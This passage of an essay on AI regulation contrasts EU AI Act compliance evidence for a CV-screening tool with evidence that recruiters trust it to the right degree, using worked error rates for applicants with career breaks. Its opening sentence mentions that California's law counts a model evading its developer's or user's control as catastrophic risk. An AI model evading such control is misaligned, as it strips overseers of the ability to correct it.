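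California's law covers controllability in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. But none of the three laws gives rejected job applicants a right to an explanation or requires that recruiters be able to override an AI tool. The laws require developers to disclose how they manage risk, which gives the public some evidence about the institutions that develop AI.

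The Illinois audits would also fill a gap in the European rules for high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the tool before it goes on sale.

### One hiring tool and two kinds of evidence

In draft guidelines from 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk. The vendor of a tool that scores CVs and recommends an interview or a rejection therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by arguing that a recruiter makes the decision.

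The evidence that the tool complies with the Act differs from the evidence that recruiters trust it to the right degree.

| Article | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that state the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Recruiters' estimates of how often it is right about each group, beside the true figures |
| 14 | Working override and stop functions, and material on automation bias | The recruiter's first judgement, the tool's advice, the final decision and the right answer |
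| 15 | Records of error rates, robustness tests and security tests | Whether recruiters' trust falls when an update makes the tool worse |
| 86 | A clear and truthful explanation for each applicant entitled to one | Whether applicants can tell from it when the tool has misread their CV |

An inspector could collect most of the compliance evidence without observing recruiters at work. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns some of this evidence into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. *Human oversight guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), is devoted to Article 14. Evidence of calibrated trust takes longer to gather, because someone has to compare what recruiters believe and do with what the tool gets right.

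A company can have all its compliance documents in order while its recruiters trust the tool too much. Suppose a panel of experienced recruiters, who don't see the tool's scores, decides which of its recommendations are right. By the panel's judgment, the tool is right for 90% of applicants with unbroken careers and 60% of those with a career break. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have had a break, so the tool is right for 84% overall. The vendor states all three percentages in the instructions.

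The company's recruiters remember only the 84% figure and apply it to everyone. That figure is correct on average, but it is 24 points too high for people with a career break and six points too low for the others. If the recruiters accept every recommendation, 80 of the 200 applicants with a break get the wrong result, and so do 80 of the other 800.

Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it is about how the provider designs the tool, and the override button works. Recruiters who accept everything the tool suggests are arguably still not overseeing it effectively. An inspector would have to watch them or study their decisions to find the problem.

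People can also have calibrated trust in a tool that does not comply with the law. Recruiters who have checked a tool's rejections for years may know when to doubt it, even if the vendor never tested its security or wrote proper instructions. The vendor would still be breaking the law once the duties apply.

The right answer is even harder to find in hiring than in a hospital. An employer learns how the people it hires perform, but not how the people it rejects would have performed. It could interview a random sample of the applicants the tool recommends rejecting. If the tool recommends rejecting 800 of 1,000 applicants, interviewing 5% of those 800 means 40 extra interviews. If one rejection in ten is wrong, the employer would find about four mistakes, which is too few to compare error rates for applicants with and without a career break. It would have to repeat the interviews over many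 rounds of hiring or pay a panel to review more CVs.

After a tool is sold, the Act requires the provider to collect data on its performance and the deployer to monitor it in line with the instructions. Neither has to measure how much recruiters trust the tool.

### Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

The European Commission states that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They argue that the EU relies on a simplistic idea of trust and promises more than regulation can deliver.

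Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are acceptable. It does not require that the people who bear those risks have a say in what counts as acceptable. For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider decides this without an outside assessor.

A system's overall risk can be acceptable even when a particular person has no reason to trust it. The vendor of the hiring tool might weigh its errors against the time it saves and the prejudices of human recruiters, and reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. But a woman returning to work after five years at home with her children would be trusting the tool to judge her own application correctly. If it misjudges 40% of people with a career break, she has little reason to trust it, however accurate it is on average across all applicants.

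Acceptable risk is also a threshold that a system either meets or fails, whereas trust comes in degrees and depends on the task. A system can meet the threshold and still work against the person who depends on it. For example, the insurer's symptom app could have good instructions, an override and a documented error rate, yet still work against its user.

The criticism applies less well to the Act as a whole. Besides limiting risk, the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, lets anyone complain to an authority, and gives some people a right to an explanation. These duties resemble what one party owes another in a relationship of trust, and they don't depend on how small the risk is.

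Defenders of the law can also reply that it was never meant to make people trust AI. Reliability, explanations and control are grounds for trust, and a law can make vendors and employers provide them whether or not anyone notices. It can't make a recruiter believe that a tool is right 60% of the time, and it shouldn't try to raise trust for its own sake.

This is a good defence of the law, but it supports the Commission's sentence only if "can trust" means "would be justified in trusting". Whether trust is justified depends on whether the rules are in force and whether someone enforces them. As of December 2026, the central duties for high-risk systems do not apply, and the standards for them are unfinished. A recruiter who trusts a hiring tool today because Europe has an AI Act therefore trusts it for a reason that has almost nothing to do with the tool.

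That could change after December 2027. High-risk systems that comply will carry the CE mark, which is already found on toys and electrical goods in Europe. If authorities find bad tools and take them off the market, the mark will give people a reason to trust a tool even if they never read its instructions. But every compliant tool will carry the same mark, so the woman with the career break would learn more from the figure for applicants like her. Article 13 requires the vendor to give such figures to the employer, not to her.
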